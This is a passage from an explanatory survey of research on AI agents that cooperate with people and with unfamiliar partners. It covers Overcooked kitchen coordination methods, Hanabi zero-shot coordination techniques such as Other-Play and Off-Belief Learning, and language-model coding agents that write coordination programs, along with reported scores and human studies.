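S# can gain by exploiting its partner, so when it stays loyal, it cooperates in the same sense as a person does. The allocators and the adviser have nothing of their own to give up. Their designers rewarded them for the players' votes or earnings, so the experiments with them show how well an agent can create conditions in which people cooperate.

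When an allocator pays players according to what they contribute, contributing may simply be the profitable choice, so high contributions may not show a willingness to cooperate against self-interest. The network game is better evidence of that willingness, because cooperating always lowers a player's payoff in the current round. With the trained agent, cooperation increased even though defectors' average payoff never fell below cooperators'. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity contributed to the increase.

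### Online players and small stakes

The players were paid volunteers from online platforms. In the network study they earned an average of $11.79 for about 27 minutes, and in the common-pool study about £15 an hour. Because the players had real incentives and the stakes were similar under every rule, the comparisons between rules are fairly reliable. The absolute levels of cooperation are less likely to apply to a fishing community whose income is at risk. Both studies by Koster and colleagues also recruited only in Britain and the United States.

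Koster and colleagues removed ways for players to communicate or organise themselves, to isolate the allocator's effect. That restriction may matter more than the money, because messages doubled mutual cooperation in the S# experiments. Groups that can talk may therefore need an allocator much less.

The games also simplify what can be regulated. In *Beyond the Matrix*, Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) point out that long-lasting fisheries mostly have rules about where, when and how to fish, rather than how much. Such rules could apply in worlds such as Harvest and Cleanup, where place and timing matter, but the common-pool allocator could only decide how much each person received.

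## Overcooked: cooking with a human partner

Unlike the public-goods and common-pool games, where people could gain at one another's expense, Overcooked always gives both players the same reward. If two capable players do badly together, they are getting in each other's way or misjudging each other's plans.

Overcooked is a 2016 video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version, Overcooked-AI, in which coordination is hard but standard reinforcement learning works well. Two cooks move around a small grid with counters, one or more pots, and unlimited onions and dishes. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns each of them 20 points. On every step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stays put, or interacts with whatever it is facing. Both players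 see the whole kitchen. Under the rules in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), neither cook moves if both try to enter the same square, so they can block each other indefinitely if neither gives way.

The five classic layouts make different demands. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained self-play agents ten times in each layout. The table gives the agents' average scores with their own training partner and with agents from other runs.

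| Layout | What it demands | Own partner | Partner from another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions in a tight space | 253 | 187 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Doing the jobs each cook is better placed for | 500 | 499 |
| Coordination Ring | Moving around a ring-shaped path without meeting head-on | 287 | 41 |
| Forced Coordination | Handing things over, because neither cook can make and serve a soup alone | 200 | 10 |
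| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it | 158 | 32 |

Swapping partners barely lowered the score in Asymmetric Advantages but lowered it by 86% in Coordination Ring. A high score in Asymmetric Advantages is therefore weak evidence that an agent can coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

### How a person takes a seat

Agents play thousands of these games a second, but a person needs a screen, a keyboard and a game that runs at a playable speed. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) present two tools for running games with people in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*. CoGrid is a library for building grid worlds, and the Multi-User Gymnasium turns a simulated world into an online experiment with instructions, a waiting room and surveys. Each step of a game with one person and one agent runs as follows.

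1. The web page draws the current state of the kitchen.
2. The person presses a key, which the program translates into an action such as "move left".
3. The agent's policy receives its observation of the same state and chooses an action.
4. The environment applies both actions together and produces the next state and the reward. The program records them, and the cycle starts again.

In most earlier platforms, the environment runs on a server, so every step has to wait for a message to travel there and back. This makes fast games unplayable on a slow connection. The Multi-User Gymnasium can avoid this delay by running the game in the player's browser, using a version of Python compiled for browsers.

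Two people in different places still need to see the same kitchen. Each browser runs its own copy of the game, starting from the same random seed. The browser applies its own player's key presses immediately and predicts the other player's, normally by repeating their last known action. If the prediction is wrong, the browser goes back and corrects it. This technique, called rollback, comes from online fighting games.

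Suppose Ann and Ben are playing, and Ben has been walking right towards a pot that holds two onions. At step 11 he drops in a third, and at step 12 he walks left. Both key presses reach Ann's browser late.

1. After step 10, Ann's browser has everyone's real actions, so it saves the state as confirmed.
2. At step 11, it has heard nothing from Ben and assumes that he is still walking right. Ann sees him pressed against the pot, which still holds two onions.
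3. At step 12, it makes the same guess.
4. Ben's two actions arrive. The browser restores the state after step 10 and replays both steps with Ben's real actions and Ann's recorded ones.
5. It draws only the result. On Ann's screen, the third onion appears in the pot and Ben jumps one square to the left.

Ann's own cook responded to her keys throughout, but she chose her moves at steps 11 and 12 while looking at a slightly wrong picture, which could matter in a study of how people react to their partners. Rollback also requires that the game can save and restore its state, and that the same seed and actions always produce the same result.

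CoGrid uses the same code for training and for play, so agents learn in the same game that people play. On a graphics processor, it runs 1,024 copies of the kitchen at once for a total of 5.6 million steps per second, compared with about 3,400 for the original Overcooked-AI. The Multi-User Gymnasium doesn't yet let players send messages. *MOSAIC* (Mousa, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a similar platform, can also put language models in the same world as people and trained policies.

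### Pairs of people improved and mixed pairs didn't

McDonald and Gonzalez tested their tools in Cramped Room, running the game on a server, so without rollback. They trained an agent by self-play with PPO, and it delivered about 7.5 soups per game when paired with a copy of itself. After they excluded inactive participants, 23 people had played 20 games with this agent and 18 pairs of people had played 20 games together.

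Human-agent pairs delivered far fewer soups than two copies of the agent did. Their scores stayed about the same over the 20 games, even though the people made a growing share of the deliveries, while pairs of people improved steadily.

McDonald and Gonzalez attribute the result to the agent's ability to do most of the work alone, which hides whatever the person learns. Another possibility is that the agent's frozen policy was the obstacle, because only the person in a mixed pair could adapt, while two people could work out a division of labour together. Testing a weaker frozen agent, or one that kept learning, would help to separate these explanations. McDonald and Gonzalez also recruited the two groups separately and used a single kitchen, and they present the result as a demonstration of the tools.

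### Practising with a model of a person

Let S(π, p) be the average total reward when an agent with policy π cooks with a partner p. In self-play, the agent trains with a copy of itself to maximise S(π, π). Carroll and colleagues instead trained the agent to maximise S(π, h), where h is a human proxy. They started with self-play and gradually replaced the copy with the proxy.

In simulation, agents trained with one proxy scored higher than self-play agents when both were tested with a different proxy. Self-play agents lost much of their score when paired with the test proxy instead of copies of themselves, and they struggled to match even a model that only imitated people. An agent trained directly with the test proxy scored far higher than the self-play agents, so the proxy's slow or clumsy play can't explain their whole drop in score.

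The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. Agents trained with a proxy outscored self-play and population-trained agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the two in the others. In some cases, a person paired with a proxy-trained agent scored significantly more than two people did. The advantage over self-play was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter even when somebody was standing in it, and people, unlike the proxy, could learn to step aside.

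Other failures came from equally rigid habits. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while their human partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, these agents acted as if all traffic would go in one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The proxy-trained agent used both pots. It kept to its route when fetching a soup by the shorter path, but usually followed the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

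A proxy can also be misleading. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that computes near-optimal moves for a given model of its partner. It did well when that model was the exact proxy it would play with, but got stuck in loops when the model was slightly different.

The proxy resembled a person, but it also acted more randomly than a trained agent, and either could explain why it helped. Its randomness let the agent paired with it practise in a wider range of situations, so any erratic partner might have had the same effect. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population training should also produce robust agents and their population-trained agents had the same problems as self-play agents. But the agents in their population had all trained together, which tends to make them alike.

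### Fictitious Co-Play: experts, learners and beginners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) built a more varied pool of training partners without recording human play. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages.

1. They train 32 self-play agents separately, so that different agents settle on different conventions. They save each one three times: before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
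2. They freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool.

The new agent maximises the average of S(π, p) over the partners p in the pool. Because the partners are frozen, they can't learn the agent's habits, so the agent has to adapt to them. The unfinished versions require no extra training, since they are by-products of training the experts.

They turned out to be essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game alongside partners the agent hadn't trained with.

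| Test partner | All three versions in the pool | Experts only | Experts only, with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents, at all skill levels | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Training with 32 experts that had different conventions therefore prepared an agent poorly for a human proxy. Varying the experts' network sizes and giving only some of them memory recovered only part of the lost performance. One likely reason is that people spend much of the game standing still. An agent trained only with experts has rarely seen an idle partner, while idle partners are common in a pool that includes half-trained and untrained agents.

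In the test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by different methods. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups overall and did at least as well as the other teams in every kitchen. These agents also moved more than the others in four of the five kitchens, which suggests they got stuck less often. They divided their work between two pots slightly more evenly than people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one pot.

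Participants preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents to all the others. They also preferred proxy-trained agents to agents from an ordinary population, which scores alone would not have shown because the two kinds of team delivered similar numbers of soups.

These results support the idea that much of a human proxy's value comes from being an imperfect partner. They don't show that human data is useless, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in Carroll and colleagues' study, so their proxy-trained agents had less to learn from. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

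Human data may matter most when people want something that the reward doesn't capture. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where a person chooses to cook tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions to the person's tomatoes, which makes a soup worth nothing. The agent's training partners had different skills and habits, but all of them had learned to maximise the same reward, so none had preferences beyond that reward.

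### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training one agent on arbitrary layouts. Habits such as "always go clockwise" or "always use the top pot" only work in particular kitchens, so an agent that has to cope with thousands of layouts might learn more general strategies, closer to the ones people use.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) still train agents by self-play, but a program generates new kitchens by moving the onions, pots and serving counters and rotating the layout. The agent maximises the average of S(π, π; m) over kitchens m. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, report that varying the kitchens alone was enough for agents to work well with people they had never met. But when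 Jha and colleagues also varied the partners, standard networks performed poorly.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents still form conventions under this kind of training. In a simple foraging game, two agents earned a reward only if both went to the same one of two goals. Agents trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions when they had a familiar partner, but their scores fell with an unfamiliar one. Even after seeing many maps, a pair still has to settle on a goal, and pairs from separate training runs can choose differently. Agents trained across Overcooked kitchens also formed different conventions. In one situation in Counter Circuit, some preferred to walk left with their onion and others to go up to the pot.

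### Varying both at once

Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), uses those differences to build a pool of partners. They train self-play agents separately across many generated kitchens and save early, middle and late versions of each. The pool contains all three versions of six of these agents. A new agent then plays in a random kitchen with a random frozen partner.

To handle so much variety, the new agent has a memory and an additional task, which is to predict what the kitchen will look like after the next step. The full objective is

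J(π) = E[ S(π, p; m) ] − λ · E[ −log P(s′ | z, a) ]

The first average is over partners p and kitchens m. In the second, z is the agent's internal summary of the game so far, a is its own action, and P is the probability its network gave to the state s′ that followed. Before weighting, the penalty is about 0.1 if the network gave that state a probability of 90% and 2.3 if it gave 10%. The weight λ sets how much prediction counts.

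To predict the next state well, an agent has to anticipate its partner. If the partner is holding an onion next to a pot, for example, the number of onions in the pot will rise only if the partner drops it in. Learning to predict the next state therefore pushes the agent to keep track of its human partner.

Zhang and colleagues compared six methods with real people:

| Method | What varies in training |
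|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | Partners' conventions and skill |
| MEP | Partners, with a reward for making the pool varied |
| CoMeDi | Partners, trained to develop different conventions |
| PACE | Partners, with a reward for identifying the current one |
| Cross-environment training | Kitchens |
| CECP | Kitchens and partners |

Seventy-three people recruited online were each assigned to either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one 200-step game with each kind of agent, in random order, and rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5. Teams with CECP scored significantly more on average than teams with any other agent. People also rated CECP as better at adapting to them, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

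The first four methods had an advantage over CECP and cross-environment training because only they had trained in the kitchens used for the test. Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods with agents as partners in another 100 new kitchens. The single-kitchen methods failed there, and CECP still did better than cross-environment training.

More varied partners can't be the whole explanation. The researchers measured how differently the agents in each pool behave in the same situation, where 0 means identical behavior. CECP's pool scored 0.299, slightly below Fictitious Co-Play's 0.309 and well below CoMeDi's 0.429. It did have the fewest near-duplicates, since its two most similar agents differed more than the closest pairs in the other pools. The variety of kitchens seems to have helped in a way that more unusual partners in a fixed kitchen did not.

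To test the prediction task, the researchers trained CECP agents without it. These agents scored clearly lower with partners from other runs throughout training. This test paired agents with each other, so it doesn't show how much prediction helped people. The human comparison doesn't show this either, because CECP differs from cross-environment training in both its partner pool and its prediction task.

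The evidence about what the agent learns is better. A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal summary whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and the classifier's accuracy improved during the game. The classifier couldn't do this with an agent trained only across kitchens. The agent's inference about its partner also affects what it does. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, the top pot contains two and the closer pot on the right contains one. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the closer pot and leave the partner to add the last onion to the top pot. With a weak partner, it tends to finish the top pot itself so that at least one soup starts cooking.

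This gives agents a reason to use memory to work out what kind of partner they have. The agents in Tessera and colleagues' Overcooked tests did not need to do this because they had trained together.

### What collisions and ratings add to the score

Kang and colleagues produced variety in another way. In their method, State-Blocked Coordination, training partners lose points for coming close to a randomly chosen state of the game:

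r̃ = r − α / (d + ε)

Here r is the ordinary reward, d is the distance between the new state and the blocked one, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the penalty falls on one side of a ring-shaped kitchen, the partner learns to go around the other side. The program gradually stops blocking states that the task requires, such as picking up a dish.

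The main agent receives only the ordinary reward and isn't told what its partner is avoiding. It plays half its games with a copy of itself and half with a blocked partner p_b, so it maximises

½ · S(π, π) + ½ · E[ S(π, p_b) ]

Both parts of the method raised scores in Counter Circuit. Agents scored 168 with partners from other runs, compared with 38 without blocked partners in training and 69 without copies. The next table compares the full method with two of the earlier ones, again with partners from other runs.

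| Layout | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-environment training | State-Blocked Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 140 | 81 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 107 | 52 | 168 |

Cross-environment training did worse than Fictitious Co-Play in three of the four kitchens, although it trained for 100 times as many steps. That fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that varied kitchens alone leave agents with private conventions. Kang and colleagues gave State-Blocked Coordination an advantage by choosing its penalty settings separately for each kitchen. They didn't compare it with CECP, so it's unclear which would do better with people.

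In their human study, 40 people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven methods in each of the five kitchens, without knowing which method they were playing with. State-Blocked Coordination had the highest average score in every kitchen. It also had the fewest collisions per delivered soup, where a collision is an attempt to move that the other player blocked. After each game, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they and the AI had coordinated well as a team, and State-Blocked Coordination received the highest ratings.

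Both measures can provide information that the score doesn't. A strong agent can get a good score by doing nearly everything itself while the person keeps out of its way, as may have happened in McDonald and Gonzalez's study, but the teamwork rating might then be low. Collisions help explain a poor score because they distinguish partners who keep blocking each other from partners who are merely slow.

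Neither measure is independent of the score, though. A pair that collides ten times has two collisions per soup if it delivers five soups but only one if it delivers ten, even though the players get in each other's way just as often. Counting collisions is of little use in Forced Coordination, where the players work in separate areas and the difficulty lies in handing things over. People may also rate teamwork higher simply because the game went well. In Kang and colleagues' study, the same method came first on score, collisions and ratings, so the extra measures support the ranking without showing that people value smooth teamwork for its own sake. Strouse and colleagues' study is better evidence of that, because participants preferred one kind of agent to another that delivered as many soups.

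### One-minute games with paid strangers

These studies are well suited to measuring how well an agent plays with a person it hasn't played with before. In the three studies of new training methods, each participant played with several kinds of agent, so differences in players' skill largely cancel out when comparing agents. The rankings are therefore more reliable than the scores, which also depend on how quickly people learn the controls.

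The rankings may change when people play with the agents for longer. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study played a single short game with each agent. Carroll and colleagues saw people learn to work around a self-play agent's habits, and McDonald and Gonzalez's pairs of people were still improving over 20 games. After an hour, people might have adapted to a rigid but fast agent, or they might be tired of it. A trained agent that adjusts to its partner's skill could benefit more from longer play, but nobody has tested these methods over long periods.

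The kitchens also limit the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues describe the eventual aim as a household robot that can help many people in many homes. Their agent came closer to that aim than earlier work because it played with new people in kitchens it had never seen. But people tested it in only two kitchens, with the same few objects and the same recipe as in training. The players could see the whole kitchen, unlike in the newer Overcooked V2, and a failed plan lost them only a few points. People who care about the result, or who can talk to their partner, may behave differently from strangers earning a small fee.

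*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) varied the size of the team. Its method rewards agents in training for actions that make a useful response from a teammate more likely, and then for moving towards patterns of play seen in high-scoring teams. Ten people each played alone with an agent, and another 20 played in pairs, each pair with one agent. Each group played in three kitchens, and the study compared the new agents with two rivals that rely on varied partners.

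With one person, the new agents scored significantly more than both rivals only in a kitchen where onions have to pass along a chain (251 points against 217 and 174). With two people, they did so only in Forced Coordination (479 against 435 and 423). A method's advantage can therefore depend on both the kitchen and the number of people in it. The game also waited for everyone to choose an action before each step, which removed the time pressure that penalizes hesitation in the other studies. Even with the better scores, people trusted the agent less than their human teammate.

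## Hanabi: cooperating through shared conventions

Players of the card game Hanabi see everyone's cards except their own, unlike the cooks in the original Overcooked, who both see the whole kitchen. Hanabi's rules also limit what players can tell one another. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a test for AI because it combines cooperation, hidden information and limited communication.

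Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, give the rules for two players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Each player holds five cards, and the team tries to play every colour in order from 1 to 5. The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

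- play a card, which scores a point if it is the next one in its colour and otherwise costs a life;
- discard a card, which regains a hint token (as does playing a 5);
- spend a token on a hint, which names a colour or number and points out all the partner's cards that match it.

A perfect score is 25. A team that loses all three lives scores zero.

### One hint, two meanings

Suppose the team has played the green 1 and 2, and nobody has discarded a green card. Bob holds one green card and Alice holds none. Alice hints "green". Bob can work out that his card is one of eight: two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 3 would score, so if he takes the hint literally, playing the card has a 25% chance of success.

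Bob can infer more from a hint if the partners share a convention. If they use colour hints only for playable cards, he knows he has a 3, but if they use them to protect valuable cards, he knows to keep the hinted card.

Now suppose the card is the green 5 and Alice means "keep this". If Bob uses the same convention, he holds the card until the team needs it. If he thinks colour hints mean "play this", he plays it immediately. The team loses a life and its only green 5, so it can no longer score more than 24. Either convention could have worked if both players had used it.

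Learning agents develop much stranger conventions. For their Other-Play study, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with SAD, which was the strongest learning method for Hanabi at the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. One agent hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card in the partner's hand, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

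### What zero-shot coordination asks for

Zero-shot coordination treats this as a problem for designers who build agents separately. They may agree in advance on a general learning rule, but not on anything specific to the game. Let the rule L turn a game into a pair of policies, one for each seat. Designers A and B run L independently and get (π_A¹, π_A²) and (π_B¹, π_B²). If J is the expected return, the aim is to choose the rule that maximises

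XP(L) = E[ ½ · J(π_A¹, π_B²) + ½ · J(π_B¹, π_A²) ]

Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²) instead, so it has no reason to prefer a policy that a stranger would also find.

In a variation on the ten-lever game, two players score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because they are worth more. Strangers who do this match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one they can both single out, so they score 0.9 every time by choosing it.

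### Other-Play: shuffle what has no fixed meaning

Other-Play finds the tenth lever by training agents with the game's symmetries shuffled. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. If Φ is the set of all such relabellings, the agent maximises

E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ

In Hanabi, Φ contains the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. In each training game, the program gives each player its own random rearrangement. What one player sees as red may be blue to the other, so a code such as "red means play your first card" stops working. The card numbers stay fixed because their order matters.

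Adding Other-Play to SAD raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. For SAD agents that also learned to predict whether their cards were playable, adding Other-Play raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07.

Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on the shuffled labels. One agent still used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are arranged. Other-Play also needs a list of the symmetries in advance, and finding them is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a method that learns approximate symmetries instead, including some that go beyond relabelling.

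### Off-Belief Learning: read the past as if it were random

Off-Belief Learning changes how an agent interprets its partner's moves. It starts from a fixed reference policy π₀ and learns a new policy π₁. At every step, the agent assumes that π₀ produced all past actions and that π₁ will produce all future ones. For an agent with history hᵢ, this gives

Q(a | hᵢ) = E[ return from taking a now and following π₁ afterwards ]

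where the average is over the possible states of the world, weighted by P(s | hᵢ, π₀). The agent chooses a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a | hᵢ)/T), where T is a small temperature.

If π₀ acts at random, a partner's choice of hint reveals nothing beyond the hint's literal content, so Bob's green card has a 25% chance of being playable, whatever Alice meant. Alice still learns to give useful hints because she expects Bob to act sensibly on the facts.

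Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob gains 10 points for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and gains 0.5 if he declines to guess.

Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10. When agents from different training runs are paired, half the pairs disagree about the code and lose 10. With Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as random. Guessing is then worth 0 on average, so he declines to guess and takes 0.5. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and 5 from removing the barrier (10 for Bob's correct guess minus 5 for the removal). She removes the barrier, and so does an Alice from any other run.

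Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀ and T, there is only one possible π₁. Repeating the process with π₁ as the reference policy gives level 2, where Bob assumes that Alice chose a helpful hint and so treats it as evidence about his card. This brings conventions back, but every run should produce the same ones.

| Method | Own partner | Partner from another run | Bot imitating human games |
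|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

At level 1, a team can score nearly 21 without any conventions. The method doesn't need a list of symmetries, but everyone must start from the same reference policy, and the training program must be able to simulate imagined hands. The proof covers only games in which players take turns, so if players move simultaneously, the designers have to put their moves in an agreed order.

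Most of the gain with the human-like bot came by level 2. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) offer a possible reason in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*. They calculate how often each play should succeed given only the hints and visible cards, then compare this with how often it actually succeeds. If players in Bob's position succeeded 80% of the time instead of the expected 25%, the "convention gap" would be 55 percentage points. On the conventions that both people and Off-Belief agents use, people did no better than level 2 agents.

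### People preferred the simpler partner

The Other-Play study also included 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. These averages include points scored before the last life was lost, so they aren't comparable with the table.

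However, a self-play agent is a weak baseline. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared Other-Play with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Participants didn't know which agent they were playing with. Their scores with the two didn't differ significantly, but they preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure and generally disliked Other-Play. According to OpenGov Asia, all 29 participants preferred SmartBot. A larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, found that a team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than measures such as the variety of the agent's actions.

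The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), or AH2AC2, replaces live players with human proxies, which are bots trained on more than 147,000 games between people. It also adds a standard test and a public leaderboard. A separate task scores how well a model predicts people's moves. The challenge's designers say the proxies still need to be validated in games with people.

Tests with the proxies already show that cross-play scores can be misleading. Chirra and colleagues tested a version of IPPO trained with a large bonus for random choices. It scored a near-perfect 24.43 with partners from other training runs, but 11.64 with the AH2AC2 bots. Agents from different runs shared conventions that the human-like bots didn't use.

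### Overcooked V2: a kitchen with something to say

Overcooked's original kitchens test conventions less than they seem to. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suspected that agents often fail with strangers simply because strangers lead them into situations they have never seen. They paired agents from different runs, recorded the situations that arose, and started later training games from them, with each agent still training only with itself. Cross-play scores rose from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit. This nearly closed the gap with self-play in Forced Coordination but left a 44-point gap in Counter Circuit, which could reflect the conflicting conventions that Zhang and colleagues found there.

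In Overcooked V2, cooks see only part of the kitchen, and the recipe changes at random. In the new test layouts, only one cook can see the recipe, and the other has to find out what to make. Serving the right dish earns 20 points and serving the wrong one costs 20. There are three kinds of layout:

- In the grounded layouts, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, at a cost of 5 points.
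- In the demonstration layouts, the other cook can watch which ingredient the informed cook puts in the pot.
- In the test-time layouts, there is no button, and the cooks must build a code during the game. Feedback after each delivery tells them whether they served the right dish.

Self-play agents develop shared signals during training, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. In the wide test-time layout, they scored 194 with their own partner and −30 with a partner they hadn't trained with. Starting training from more varied situations raised the score with new partners only to −12, and Other-Play raised it to −11. Fictitious Co-Play scored highest with new partners, at 23. A fixed policy can't solve this layout, because new partners have to learn each other's signals as they play.

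### Language models fail a one-bit game

Language models might have an advantage here, since they are trained on text about how people communicate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine small games, including the cat-and-dog game. Some models chose each move themselves, while others wrote a program for both roles in a single attempt.

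Models choosing their own moves in the cat-and-dog game scored well below the safe 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched on the light to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 guessed "dog". In its reasoning, Gemini described either code as arbitrary, but it chose one to avoid spending points on the barrier. Several models switched on the light whichever animal they saw, so the signal carried no information.

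Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-14B found the safe solution, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always used the light. Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time without this information but only about 5% of the time with it, even though its copies had no consistent code. Models chose the safe option when they all received the same written principles for coordinating. The programs written in one attempt also worked much better when paired with themselves than with one another.

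### Programs that coordinate with strangers

Chirra and colleagues returned to the question with newer models and gave them time to test their programs. They use the term "coding agent" for a language model with tools for writing and running code.

1. The model receives the rules of the game and the goal of scoring well with independently written partners. It has no access to the internet, the simulator's source code or other runs, and each run words the instructions differently.
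2. It writes a policy as a program that uses only what a player has observed.
3. It tests the program in games against copies of itself, studies the results and revises it, for up to two hours.
4. It submits the version it expects to do best with strangers, which may not be the one with the highest self-play score.
5. In the test, the program plays without any further help from the model.

The researchers ran each model six times and paired the resulting agents for 1,024 games per pairing. The table gives the agents' scores with their own partners, then with partners from other runs.

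| Layout | Self-play agents | Best earlier method, strangers only | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154, −55 | 46 | 134, 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164, −12 | 83 | 158, 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145, −81 | 7 | 174, 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194, −30 | 23 | 231, 218 |
| Demonstration, wide | 195, 40 | 62 | 212, 203 |

The test-time results are the most striking because the programs can't rely on a code agreed in training. In one of Fable's programs for the wide layout, the informed cook stands on the left and faces left for one recipe, and does the opposite for the other. The cook who can't see the recipe starts with 17 hypotheses about which of its partner's movements matter and what they mean. It updates the probabilities of these hypotheses after deliveries.

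A program GPT-6 Astra wrote for the simple layout adapts in both roles. The informed cook places a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient its partner uses. It repeats signals that worked and tries others if nothing happens. If the signal changes while food is in the pot, the other cook treats the change as a correction. The programs are fixed before the game, but their rules let two unfamiliar partners develop a code as they play.

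Some models scored much lower with a stranger than with their own partner. In the wide test-time layout, Claude Opus 5 dropped from 209 to 120, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna from 67 to 4. When programs from different model families played together, pairs of Astra and Fable programs did best.

These results contradict the earlier finding that programs written by language models coordinate poorly, though they don't cover models that choose each move themselves. Better models explain much of the change. Astra's single-attempt programs still beat the strongest earlier learning method in nine of ten environments. Across three models, programs that were tested and revised had higher cross-play scores than single-attempt programs in 25 of 30 comparisons. One exception was Astra in the wide test-time layout, where its single-attempt programs scored 185 with strangers and its revised programs scored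 177.

### Did the models already know the answers?

The models' training data may have included material about these benchmarks. To check, Chirra and colleagues asked the models to name Overcooked V2's six test layouts, describe what makes each one difficult and draw them. Astra couldn't name any of the layouts or explain what made them difficult, yet its programs outperformed all the earlier methods. Fable named all six, but no model drew a layout exactly.

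The researchers also designed two new layouts. In one, Block Grid, IPPO agents scored 90 with their own partners and 31 with strangers, while Astra's programs scored 74 and 66. This is good evidence that the programs weren't memorised solutions, but they may still have benefited from shared background knowledge, such as similar ideas about which signals are natural. People also rely on such knowledge when they cooperate with strangers, so it isn't necessarily a flaw, though it makes the comparison with agents trained from scratch uneven.

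### Yokai and a human reference score

By 2026, the best methods had near-perfect cross-play scores in Hanabi, which left little room to measure progress. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a test based on another cooperative card game. Players secretly look at face-down cards and move them, trying to group them by colour. They have to remember where each card went and work out what their partner's moves reveal.

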